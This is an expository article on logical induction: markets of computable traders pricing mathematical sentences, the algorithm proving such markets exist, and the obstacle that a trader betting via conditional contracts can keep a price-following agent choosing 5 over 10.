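# Logical induction for agents: learning from traders who bet, and the trader who keeps a good strategy untried

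## Probabilities as prices in a betting market

Logical induction addresses a gap in probability theory by assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute. Simple computer programs bet on these statements in a market, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Because the method gives a probability for any statement in a formal language, including statements about what an action would lead to, it also looks like a natural basis for an agent that must decide what to do. This use is difficult, however, because a bet on the result of an action is settled only if the agent takes that action.

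### Two kinds of ignorance

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output, and Garrabrant and colleagues separate two reasons why. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the person has not worked out the digit. Ignorance of the coin toss is *empirical*, because the person has to look at the coin to learn how it fell. Ignorance of the digit is *logical*. The definition of pi already fixes the answer, so the person can remove the doubt by thinking or computing more.

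Ordinary probability theory handles the coin well. A reasoner starts with a probability for heads and revises it by Bayes' theorem when relevant evidence arrives. But the theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. By one of its laws, B is at least as probable as A if A implies B. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so φ must be as certain as "1+1=2". If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives φ a probability of zero. Either way, a reasoner who obeys the laws must already have the right answer. A sensible person who hadn't computed the digit would give φ a probability of about 10 per cent, which breaks the laws. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950.

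One repair is to apply the law only after somebody has proved the implication. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. The repair allows a probability of 10 per cent, but it doesn't explain why 10 per cent is better than 60, which is what we need to know before there is a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues base their answer on an old argument for the laws of probability, made by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone whose probabilities break these laws will accept as fair a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. This standard is far too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other party lacks, such as the digit, can win for certain. Only a reasoner who knew every logical truth would be safe. The 2016 proposal relaxes the standard by requiring only that a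 reasoner avoid unlimited losses to betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out.

### Sentences, shares and traders

The market trades shares in the sentences of a formal language, usually that of arithmetic, which can express "Goldbach's conjecture holds" as well as "this program, run on input 7, outputs 0". A share is worth 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence, and traders can buy or sell at that price. The price is also the sentence's probability, so a sentence priced at 75 cents has a probability of 75 per cent that day.

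The *deductive process* settles the bets. It is a list of sentences that grows day by day and never loses an entry (D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on), like a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. Such a list is reliable but very slow. The aim is to give high prices to sentences that will eventually appear on it, and low prices to those it will eventually rule out, before the list settles them.

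The bettors are *traders*, programs that each submit a daily order to buy or sell shares of sentences. The quantities may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents and a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net outlay of 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the holdings are worth 4 dollars. If it is true, they are worth 3, because the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold. The trader comes out ahead in both cases because its profit on the first two sentences is larger than its possible loss on Goldbach's conjecture.

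The framework considers only traders that are *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time a trader needs to write its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Traders may therefore compute for longer each day, within that limit. Polynomials are a convenient choice, but the framework does not depend on them. A stricter limit would give a cruder market that runs faster.

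### Exploiting a market

A trader's winning a bet proves little against a market, since somebody stands to win at any price strictly between 0 and 1. A trader exploits the market if its gains have no limit but its losses do. In the 2016 example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the sentence enters the deductive process on day 4. The trader's position, net of what it has paid, then changes as follows:

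| Day | Paid so far (dollars) | Net worth at worst | Net worth at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −1.50 | +1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | +2.50 | +2.50 |
| 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

For the first three days, the list leaves open the possibility that the shares are worthless. From the fourth day on, the list rules this out, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. The trader never risks losing more than 1.50.

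The general definition needs the notion of a *world*, which is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects the words "and", "or" and "not". On day n the open worlds are those that make everything in Dₙ true. Each open world puts a value on what the trader holds, net of the cash it has spent. Now collect all these values, over every day and every world open on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …; W a world open on day n }

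Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including cash. The trader exploits the market if this collection is bounded below but not above.

If the market simply paid out a dollar whenever a proof appeared, it would price the *provability* of each sentence, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) explain in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. Many sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. A share in such a sentence and a share in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two must be true. Valuing holdings by open worlds avoids this. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all, and "φ or ψ" then appears on the list. At least one of the two is true in every world still open, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader has made at least 5 dollars, even if no proof of φ or of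 ψ ever appears.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process there is a logical inductor that a computer can run. They prove it by giving an algorithm that sets prices against the pooled orders of more and more traders while capping what each can lose. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that prices already reflect whatever a trader could profit from knowing. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that the criterion allows traders to profit, some of them a lot, provided that none can go on profiting forever from a bounded stake.

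### A sentence about its own price

A market over all sentences of arithmetic includes sentences about the market itself, since a program computes its prices and arithmetic can describe programs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At a price of 40 cents, χ is true, a share pays a dollar, and every buyer gains 60 cents. At 60 cents, or at exactly 50, χ is false and every seller keeps the whole price. A trader that buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price would therefore always make money. If the rules allowed such a trader, no market could be a logical inductor.

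The rules therefore require each quantity in an order to be a *continuous* function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the order. A continuous order that buys χ at 40 cents and sells it at 60 must be zero at some price in between, where the trader neither buys nor sells χ. One can also read the requirement as allowing a trader to see prices only to some finite precision.

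A trader cannot reliably profit by selling χ at exactly 50 cents, even though χ is false at that price. Orders must vary continuously with price, so a trader who sells at exactly 50 cents also sells at slightly lower prices, where χ is true and each share sold loses the trader about half a dollar. The market sets its prices after receiving the day's orders, so it can choose a lower price. For ordinary sentences, the continuity requirement barely limits traders, because an order that changes steeply with price works almost as well as one that switches suddenly. Sentences like χ matter once an agent acts on the market's prices, because what the agent will do then depends on those prices.

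### What an agent could rely on

The criterion refers only to traders and their winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it, nearly always by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it didn't, it would repeatedly fall below one level and rise above a higher one, and a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high, without having to predict the swings. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems converge to 1, those of refutable sentences to 0, and those of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute to values strictly between 0 and 1.

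A logical inductor can price a provable sentence accurately long before a proof appears. A program that prices every sentence at 0 until a proof appears and at 1 afterwards also converges to the right price on every provable sentence, but only after the proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but needs vastly more time on each successive input, and no single proof covers all inputs. The sentence "On input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved for each n by running the program to the end. For every n past some point, a logical inductor prices the nth sentence close to 1 by day n, however many years the run would take. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy when the price dips, wait for the proof, and collect the payout. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas that he began to trust the ones he could not yet check.

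Where there is no pattern to find, the prices match frequencies. The paper's example again uses the digits of pi. A program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader could compute it and bet on the answer. The paper therefore uses the sentence "The digit of pi in position Ack(n,n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no trader can compute the digit in time. If no efficient method picks out a stretch of such digits in which 7s are more or less common than elsewhere, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents, the sensible answer that probability theory ruled out at the start. Much later, when the computation finishes, that sentence's price goes to 0 or 1.

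Calibration means that about 80 per cent of the sentences priced at around 80 cents turn out true, and it holds provided that the proportion of true ones settles down. But that proportion may never settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true or false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences those prices look much too low, and after the next false block they look much too high. Garrabrant and colleagues can rule out a lasting bias in such sequences only where there is good feedback, meaning that a fast program can find out how the earlier cases came out before the market has to price the next one. In mathematics, spacing the cases far enough apart achieves this. An agent that bets on the results of its own actions cannot count on such feedback,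 because it never learns the result of an action it doesn't take, however long it waits.

The last property is self-trust, meaning that logical inductors come to give their later prices more weight than their current ones when they price sentences. A person working on a hard problem generally does the same, expecting to have a better opinion of it next year than today. Results by Kurt Gödel and others in the 1930s show that proof systems cannot have the strong form of this self-trust, which is one reason it matters that a system of probabilities can have something close to it. An agent that plans over many days has to rely on its later judgment in much the same way.

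All of these guarantees are asymptotic. The prices eventually become right, but the guarantees put no useful limit on how long that takes. Another theorem in the same paper shows how little they constrain the prices on any particular day. If you set every price of a logical inductor to zero on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor, and the same is true if you do this on any finite number of days, even the first million. The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and states outright that it is not a procedure for making decisions, even about what to compute next. These limits may not matter to a mathematician who only wants true beliefs in the end, but an agent also has to act on day 23, and the criterion alone does not bound the harm from early mistakes.

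### Coins as well as digits

An agent needs probabilities for coin flips as well as for mathematical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues say they deal only with logical uncertainty, but some of their theorems also apply to empirical data. One can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, which appear in no axiom and stand for the successive bits of a data stream. Every finite string of bits is then consistent with the axioms, so the market must put some price on each. The limiting price of any string is at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor due to Ray Solomonoff that gives more probability to data with short descriptions. In that sense a logical inductor can learn from experience. However, the theorem concerns limiting prices, which a computer can approach but never finish computing.

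Conditioning on an observation ψ works as in ordinary probability theory. The new price of φ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. The new prices also form a logical inductor, for the old axioms with ψ added. The paper extends this to an endless sequence of added sentences as long as a fast program can generate the sequence, but real observations come with no such program.

The other, simpler way is to add observations to the list of sentences that the deductive process produces. The accounts work the same way whether "the coin fell heads" comes from a proof or a camera. Once the sentence is on the list, the worlds in which the coin fell tails are ruled out and the shares settle. Strictly, the 2016 definition requires that a program could generate the deductive process, which rules out a list fed by real coin tosses. "Logical Induction" mentions in a footnote that an inductor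 can be given access to randomness by feeding it one random bit a day, but does not develop the idea. Some later expositions refer to observations instead of theorems throughout, or have the same market predict a stream of data. This is the natural reading for an agent. "The reward on day 12 was 10" is then treated like any other sentence, and bets on it settle when the reward comes in.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also consider claims that proof and observation might never settle. "Bob will die" is verifiable because, if it is true, we will eventually see him die. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, and one can bet on it by paying the holder a dollar now and taking it back if Bob dies. But no finite part of an endless grid of black and white squares can prove or refute the claim that some column is black all the way up. Checking ever larger windows doesn't help either. If the square in column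 x and row y is black exactly when x is at least y, then every square window that starts from the corner has a fully black last column, but no column is black all the way up. For sentences with enough alternations of "some" and "every", they show that no computable payment rule can make payments that always approach the truth.

Their substitute is a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of a share in "there is an x such that…" may name finitely many x's and exchange the share for one in the claim that at least one of them will do. The holder of a share in "for every x…" must accept a similar exchange, in which the opponent names the x's. Each exchange removes a "some" or an "every", until only a fact that can be looked up remains. In the simplest play of the grid example, the holder names a column, the opponent names a row, and anybody can check the colour of the square.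 The price of a share is then what traders will pay to play. The authors accept that this differs from the probability that the claim is true, because a share in a true claim is of little use to a holder who cannot find the column. They connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that to assert that something exists one must be able to produce it.

They also argue, too strongly, that logical induction does not address how a claim such as "x has property P" bears on "something has property P". With the axioms of logic on the list, the limiting price of the general claim can be no lower than that of any single instance. But the price of "every number has property P" need not rise to 1 as one number after another is shown to have P. Garrabrant and colleagues list this rise among the things a good reasoner might be expected to achieve, and point out that no computable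 method can achieve it for all such claims while its prices also obey the laws of probability in the limit. The game gets around this limitation by giving up prices that can be read as probabilities.

Another of their complaints is stronger. A market that settles its bets by proofs from one set of axioms gives no reason to believe those axioms, and they would like formal theories to earn belief by making money, as traders do. The 2016 results go a little way towards this. If stronger theories, such as standard set theory, are consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to put a high price on the claim that these theories yield no contradiction in any proof up to some enormous length. But the chosen deductive process, not the traders, still determines which sentences count as true.

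## How the market sets prices and limits each trader's losses

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market can meet the requirement that no fast program can exploit it. They do so by writing out an algorithm with three parts. MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that a given order can gain almost nothing. Budgeter reduces a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than its budget. TradingFirm adds up the reduced orders of all traders, and MarketMaker sets the prices against the total. The details of the algorithm determine which traders can move a price, how far, and for how long, so they matter to an agent that acts on these prices.

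### Prices at which an order cannot win

MarketMaker handles one order a day. For each sentence being traded, the order gives a formula for the number of shares instead of a fixed number. The formulas combine prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a restricted division, 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. MarketMaker can therefore calculate what the order would buy or sell at any prices it might post.

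Suppose an order trades in a single sentence φ and asks for q(p) = 3 − 5p shares when the price is p dollars. At 20 cents it buys two shares, and at 80 cents it sells one. The proof uses a rule that raises the price if the order buys, lowers it if the order sells, and never leaves the range from 0 to 1:

fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + q(p)))

The rule serves only to find the price it leaves unchanged, so it doesn't matter that adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense. Here the price is unchanged when p = p + 3 − 5p, which gives p = 0.60. At 60 cents the order is for zero shares, so it gains nothing whether φ is true or false. Applying the rule repeatedly from 50 cents would not find this price, because the price would move to a dollar, then to 0, and alternate between the two forever.

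Other orders trade at every price. If an order buys two shares whatever the price, the rule leaves only a price of 1 dollar unchanged. The order still goes through, but each share costs a dollar and pays at most a dollar. Similarly, an order that sells at every price pushes the price to 0, and the seller receives nothing for a promise that may cost a dollar.

The same argument works for any number of sentences. In a world W, an order's gain is the sum, over all the sentences it trades, of

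q(φ) × (W(φ) − p(φ))

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Suppose the rule leaves every price unchanged. If the order buys φ, then p(φ) must be 1, so the second factor is zero or negative. If the order sells φ, then p(φ) must be 0, so the second factor is zero or positive while q(φ) is negative. No term in the sum can be positive, and the order cannot gain in any world.

Such prices exist because the rule is continuous. With one sentence, the rule maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, so its graph must meet the line on which output equals input. For many sentences, the same result follows by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unchanged. The proof requires orders to be continuous because if an order switched abruptly from buying a share to selling one at 50 cents, the rule would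 change every price.

There may also be more than one such point. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares φ with its double negation, "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in quantities equal to the difference in price. Applied to this order, the rule swaps the two prices, so it leaves any pair of equal prices unchanged. The trader forces the market to give the two sentences the same price, but does not affect whether both cost 10 cents or both cost 90. If the orders allow several sets of prices, the market uses whichever it tries first.

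The exact fixed point may be irrational. For example, an order for 1 − 2p² shares at price p buys and sells nothing only when p is 1/√2, about 70.71 cents. MarketMaker therefore accepts any fractional prices at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out true. At 70 cents, this order buys 0.02 shares and can gain at most 0.6 cents. That is acceptable on day 7, when the limit is about 0.78 cents, but not on day 8, when it is about 0.39. MarketMaker tries every possible list of fractional prices in turn until one passes. Each test is finite because an order mentions finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in finitely many combinations. Sentences that the order does not trade get a price of 0.

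The limits for all days add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1. An order-maker that faces MarketMaker every day therefore only ever gains less than one dollar in total, in every world. This includes worlds that contradict everything the deductive process has shown, because MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process.

### What a trader can afford to lose

MarketMaker protects the market against one trader, but the market has to withstand all of them. Adding their orders together would not work, because the losses of a foolish trader with unlimited money can hide the gains of a clever one. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day at any price, while another sells one every day at any price. Their orders cancel, so MarketMaker can leave the price at 50 cents forever. The combined order never gains anything, but the buyer gains 50 cents a day without limit, at the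 seller's expense.

Budgeter removes the unlimited money. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and produces a copy of the trader that can never be more than b dollars down in any open world, meaning any world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. On most days the copy submits the trader's own order. If that order could take it below −b, Budgeter multiplies every quantity in the order by the same fraction:

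s = the smallest value, over all open worlds W, of 1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + N(W)))

N(W) is the net worth in W of everything the trader has bought and sold on earlier days, so b + N(W) is the money it has left in that world. L(W) is what today's order would lose there. The value is 1 if the trader has enough money to cover the loss, and otherwise it is the fraction of the loss that the trader can cover. Because L(W) depends on today's prices, s is also a formula in those prices, and it is continuous, so the trimmed order is still legitimate.

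For example, take a budget of 5 dollars. On day 1 the trader buys ten shares of φ at 30 cents, for 3 dollars. On day 2 it wants ten shares of ψ at 40 cents, for another 4 dollars. Neither sentence is settled and nothing connects them, so there are four cases:

| Case still open on day 2 | Net worth after day 1 (dollars) | Money left (dollars) | Loss on the day-2 order (dollars) | Fraction allowed |
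|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | +7 | 12 | none | 1 |
| φ true, ψ false | +7 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| φ false, ψ true | −3 | 2 | none | 1 |
| φ false, ψ false | −3 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

The smallest fraction applies, so the copy buys only five shares of ψ, for 2 dollars. If both sentences are false, it will have lost exactly 5 dollars.

The 3 dollars staked on φ count as lost, even though φ may well turn out true and pay 10. If φ appears on the list before the second order, the worlds in the last two rows are ruled out, the trader has 12 dollars left in every remaining world, and the full order for ψ goes through. A proof that links the two sentences can also allow the full order. If "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the last row is ruled out, and the trader can buy all ten shares of ψ.

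Budgeter also has a stricter rule, which depends on what the original trader would have been worth without any trimming. If this value has reached −b or less in any world that was open at the time, the copy submits nothing on any later day. In the example, the untrimmed trader would have been 7 dollars down after day 2 if both sentences were false. The copy with a budget of 5 therefore stops trading for good after day 2, even if φ and ψ are both proved on day 3 and the original trader was right. Each copy thus submits at most one trimmed order, following its trader exactly before that order and stopping after it.

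This harsh rule makes the loss limit easy to prove. While the copy is trading, it has made the same earlier trades as the original, so it has b + N(W) dollars left in each open world W, and its trimmed order cannot lose more than that. Once it stops, its worst possible loss cannot grow, because it makes no new trades and new entries on the list only rule out possible outcomes. Budgeter also does not hold back any trader that could exploit the market. By definition, such a trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A copy with a budget larger than that amount never has an order trimmed, so it makes the same unlimited gains.

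### Adding up every trader

Nobody can know in advance which budget a trader will need, so TradingFirm includes copies of every trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars, and so on. No program can decide in general which programs are fast, so the numbered list of traders pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that has not produced a valid order within its limit submits an empty order that day. Every efficiently computable trader therefore appears on the list, usually many times with different time limits.

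TradingFirm multiplies the orders of trader number k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and adds up the results. The first trader's copy with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 1/4, its copy with a budget of 2 dollars has a weight of 1/8, and so on. The budgets grow by a dollar at a time while the weights halve, so even an endless row of copies can lose only a limited amount. For trader number k, the most that all its copies can lose is

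2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …)

We can find the sum in brackets by splitting it into rows. The first row is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the second is 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, the third is 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4, and so on. Together the rows contain 1/2 once, 1/4 twice, 1/8 three times and so on, and their total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Trader number k can therefore lose at most 2 × 2⁻ᵏ dollars, which is 1 dollar for the first trader, 50 cents for the second, and about a fifth of a cent for the tenth. All the traders together can lose at most 2 dollars, and the first trader accounts for half of that limit.

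TradingFirm also has to finish its work each day, so trader number k joins only on day k, and there are n traders on day n. To handle the infinitely many budgets, TradingFirm calculates an amount, Cₙ, larger than any of these traders could have lost so far, even if every bet had gone wrong. Each trader's copies with budgets above Cₙ are identical to the original trader, so TradingFirm can replace them with one copy that has their combined weight.

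The traders need much less knowledge than the experts in the usual methods for combining predictions, who each have to predict what will happen. The trader that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" doesn't use the meaning of φ or estimate whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues think much of the method's power comes from this, since each trader can correct one inconsistency in the market's prices and leave everything else to other traders.

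### Why no trader exploits the market

Each day, TradingFirm computes its combined order from past prices, and MarketMaker then sets that day's prices in response to this order. The proof that no trader exploits the resulting market is short.

Suppose some efficiently computable trader did exploit it. This trader is on the list, say in place k, and its possible losses always stay below some whole number b. It misses the first few days, before it joins, but these can change its worth only by a fixed amount. One can therefore choose b large enough that the copy with budget b is never trimmed and also makes unlimited gains. Let G be this copy's worth in some open world on some day. TradingFirm holds the copy's position with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. In that same world, all the other copies together have lost at most 2 dollars. TradingFirm's own worth is therefore at least

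2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × G − 2

If G can grow without limit, so can this amount. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below 1 dollar in every world, so the supposed trader cannot exist.

The argument would fail without the budgets, because the other traders' losses could then grow as fast as G. It would also fail without the shrinking weights, because infinitely many traders who could each lose a dollar could together lose an unlimited amount. Although TradingFirm is not an efficient program, it is computable, and the market may use as much time as it needs. MarketMaker can therefore defeat TradingFirm, and with it every efficient trader.

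The inequality also limits each trader's winnings. Since 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × G − 2 is less than 1, G must be less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The first trader can win at most 12 dollars from the market if its losses stay below 1 dollar, and the tenth can win at most 98,304 dollars if its losses stay below 5 dollars. The criterion requires only that some limit exist. For traders far down the list, the limit is so high that we can learn almost nothing from it about how the market will treat them in any period of practical interest.

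### What the algorithm costs and how slowly it learns

Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make the algorithm fast, and they do not give its running time, which depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. By a rough count, on day 10 there are about 10³⁰ ways to price ten sentences in steps of 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, and for each set of prices MarketMaker has to check 1,024 ways of making the sentences true or false. Budgeter must also consider every open way of settling the sentences that a trader has traded so far, and the number of cases doubles with each unrelated sentence. The researchers acknowledge the "abysmal runtime" and compare the method with Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which nobody can run but which has inspired practical methods for combining predictions.

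There is also no useful guarantee about how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose that once a certain sentence is on the list of proved sentences, the trader in place 20 buys one share of it on each day when the price is 90 cents or less. The trader gains at least 10 cents each time and risks nothing. By the limit above, with b = 1, it can win at most about 6.3 million dollars, so the proof allows the market to underprice the sentence this much on as many as 63 million days. The market may do far better than this.

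No logical inductor can come with a general guarantee of how soon the prices of sentences not yet proved will converge. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. One could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ, and succeeds if φ is provable. The second looks for a day, later than the one named for some margin, on which the price of φ is still below 1 by more than that margin. If φ isn't provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can name these days. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days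 the prices take to converge, and leave its size as an open problem.

### Whose bets move the price

In the meantime, the price of a sentence depends largely on who is trading in it and with how much money. Suppose two traders disagree about a sentence that nobody else trades. The first trader on the list thinks it is worth 80 cents and orders 0.8 − p shares, so that it buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second thinks it is worth 30 cents and orders 0.3 − p. These orders are too small for Budgeter to trim at any price, so the copies of the first trader have a combined weight of 1/2 and those of the second a combined weight of 1/4. Leaving aside MarketMaker's small tolerance, the price must satisfy

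1/2 × (0.8 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0

which gives about 63 cents. If the two traders swapped places on the list, the price would be about 47 cents. The evidence and the traders' opinions would be the same in both cases.

The proof requires only that each efficient trader appear somewhere on the list, so any computable order gives a logical inductor, even one that puts an absurd trader first. This may be seen as a strength, because the guarantees don't depend on choosing a good order. But for an agent that must act before the limit, the order works like a set of initial prejudices, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

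Past winnings can outweigh a low place on the list. In an early draft of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe how foolish traders quickly lose their money while brilliant ones make a fortune and trade in larger volumes, so that prices come to reflect the views of traders who were right before. The term b + N(W) produces this effect in the algorithm. The eighth trader's copy with a budget of 1 dollar has 1/128 of the weight of the first trader's corresponding copy. If the eighth trader wins 127 dollars on bets that the deductive process has settled, this copy can stake 128 dollars on its next order. Its weighted stake then equals the largest that the first trader's copy could make at the start. Budgeter only raises the limit, so the trader must still place the larger order itself. The formula also adds together winnings from all subjects, so a trader that grew rich by predicting the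 outputs of programs can spend the money on a sentence about an unrelated subject in which it has no record.

A trader loses influence as its copies use up their budgets and stop for good. This can happen even if the deductive process never settles a bet against the trader, because possible losses on open bets count against each copy's budget. Suppose a trader sells one share a day of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and the price stays at 50 cents. Each sale adds 50 cents to what the trader would lose if the sentence were true, so its copy with a budget of 1 dollar stops after day 2, the next after day 4, and so on. After 20 days, only the copies with budgets above 10 dollars remain, and they have 1/1,024 of the original combined weight.

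A more careful trader avoids this by waiting for the deductive process to settle one bet before it makes another. Like any trader that keeps its total open stakes below a fixed sum, it loses influence only if it loses bets. Budgeter reduces a trader's influence for losses it has suffered or might still suffer, but not for being wrong about a question that never costs it anything. If a bet is called off and the stake returned, the trader's net worth in every open world is the same as before the bet, so it can make the same bet every day without losing influence.

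## How a trader can keep a good strategy from being tried

A trader that gets its stake back every time keeps its influence, however wrong its bets are. This is harmless if nobody acts on the prices. But an agent that uses the prices to choose its actions may avoid an action because of a bet on its result, and avoiding the action voids the bet and returns the trader's stake.

### An agent that follows the prices

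The simplest agent of this kind makes one decision per round. Each round ends with a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the round went for the agent. Before acting, the agent looks up the market's expected utility for each action, given that it takes that action. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The agent finds the probability of an outcome given an action by dividing one price by another, just as when it conditions on an observation. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the train" costs 40 cents, and a share of "the agent takes the train and arrives on time" costs 30 cents. The market's probability that the agent arrives on time, given that it takes the train, is then 30/40, or 75 per cent.

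Traders can bet on this figure through a *conditional contract*, a bet on the result of an action that is void if the agent doesn't take the action. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, relies on such contracts, and Sam Eisenstat explains in a reply to the post that traders can build them from ordinary bets. In the train example, the buyer of a contract buys one share of "takes the train and arrives on time" for 30 cents. The buyer also sells three quarters of a share of "takes the train", which brings in 30 cents. The contract therefore costs nothing to enter, and it can end in three ways:

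| What happens | Bought share pays (dollars) | Owed on the sold shares (dollars) | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the train, arrives on time | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Takes the train, arrives late | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Does not take the train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer is in the position of someone who paid 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the train is on time, with a full refund if the agent travels some other way. In general, to bet on a result S of an action A, the buyer buys shares of "A and S" and sells P(A and S)/P(A) shares of A for each one, where P is the price. The sale then raises exactly what the purchase costs.

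A contract on utility works the same way. At a price of 30 cents, the buyer gains the utility in dollars minus 30 cents if the agent takes the action, and nothing otherwise. Traders can create a payment equal to the utility by combining a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "the utility is more than 0", "the utility is more than 0.1", and so on up to 0.9. If the utility is 0.5, five of the ten sentences are true and the bundle pays 50 cents. Traders can use finer steps for utilities that are not whole tenths.

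### Five or ten

Garrabrant applies this agent to a choice that should be easy. In each round the agent outputs either 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of the number, so 5 brings 0.5 and 10 brings 1. The agent outputs 5 if the market's expected utility given 5 is higher than given 10, and otherwise outputs 10. There is a logical inductor with which the agent ends up choosing 5, round after round, so the result one would like to prove, that it ends up choosing 10, does not hold in general.

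The construction resembles the 2016 algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. The proof that no trader exploits the market still works, because it requires only a finite limit on the traders' combined losses. The rich trader spends its money on conditional contracts, which hold the expected utility given 5 at about 0.5 and the expected utility given 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on 5 were accurate and its bets on 10 are void. It can then do the same in the next round with as much money as before. Such a trader is *malicious* only in the sense that its bets make a good strategy look bad and so keep the agent from trying it.

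Suppose the malicious trader has 98 dollars and all the other traders together have 2. The others expect 10 to bring a utility of 1, and they stake all their money on contracts on 10 in every round. At a price of 2 cents, they can buy 100 contracts. A seller risks 98 cents on each contract, so the malicious trader has enough money to sell exactly 100, and the buy and sell orders balance at that price. This example ignores the bets on 5, which settle at the price the traders paid.

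| Round | Price of a contract on 10 (dollars) | Agent takes | Malicious trader's money afterwards | Other traders' money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5 | 98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 98 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 5 | 98 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 5 | 98 | 2 |
| 1,001, if the agent takes 10 for some other reason | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,002 | about 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

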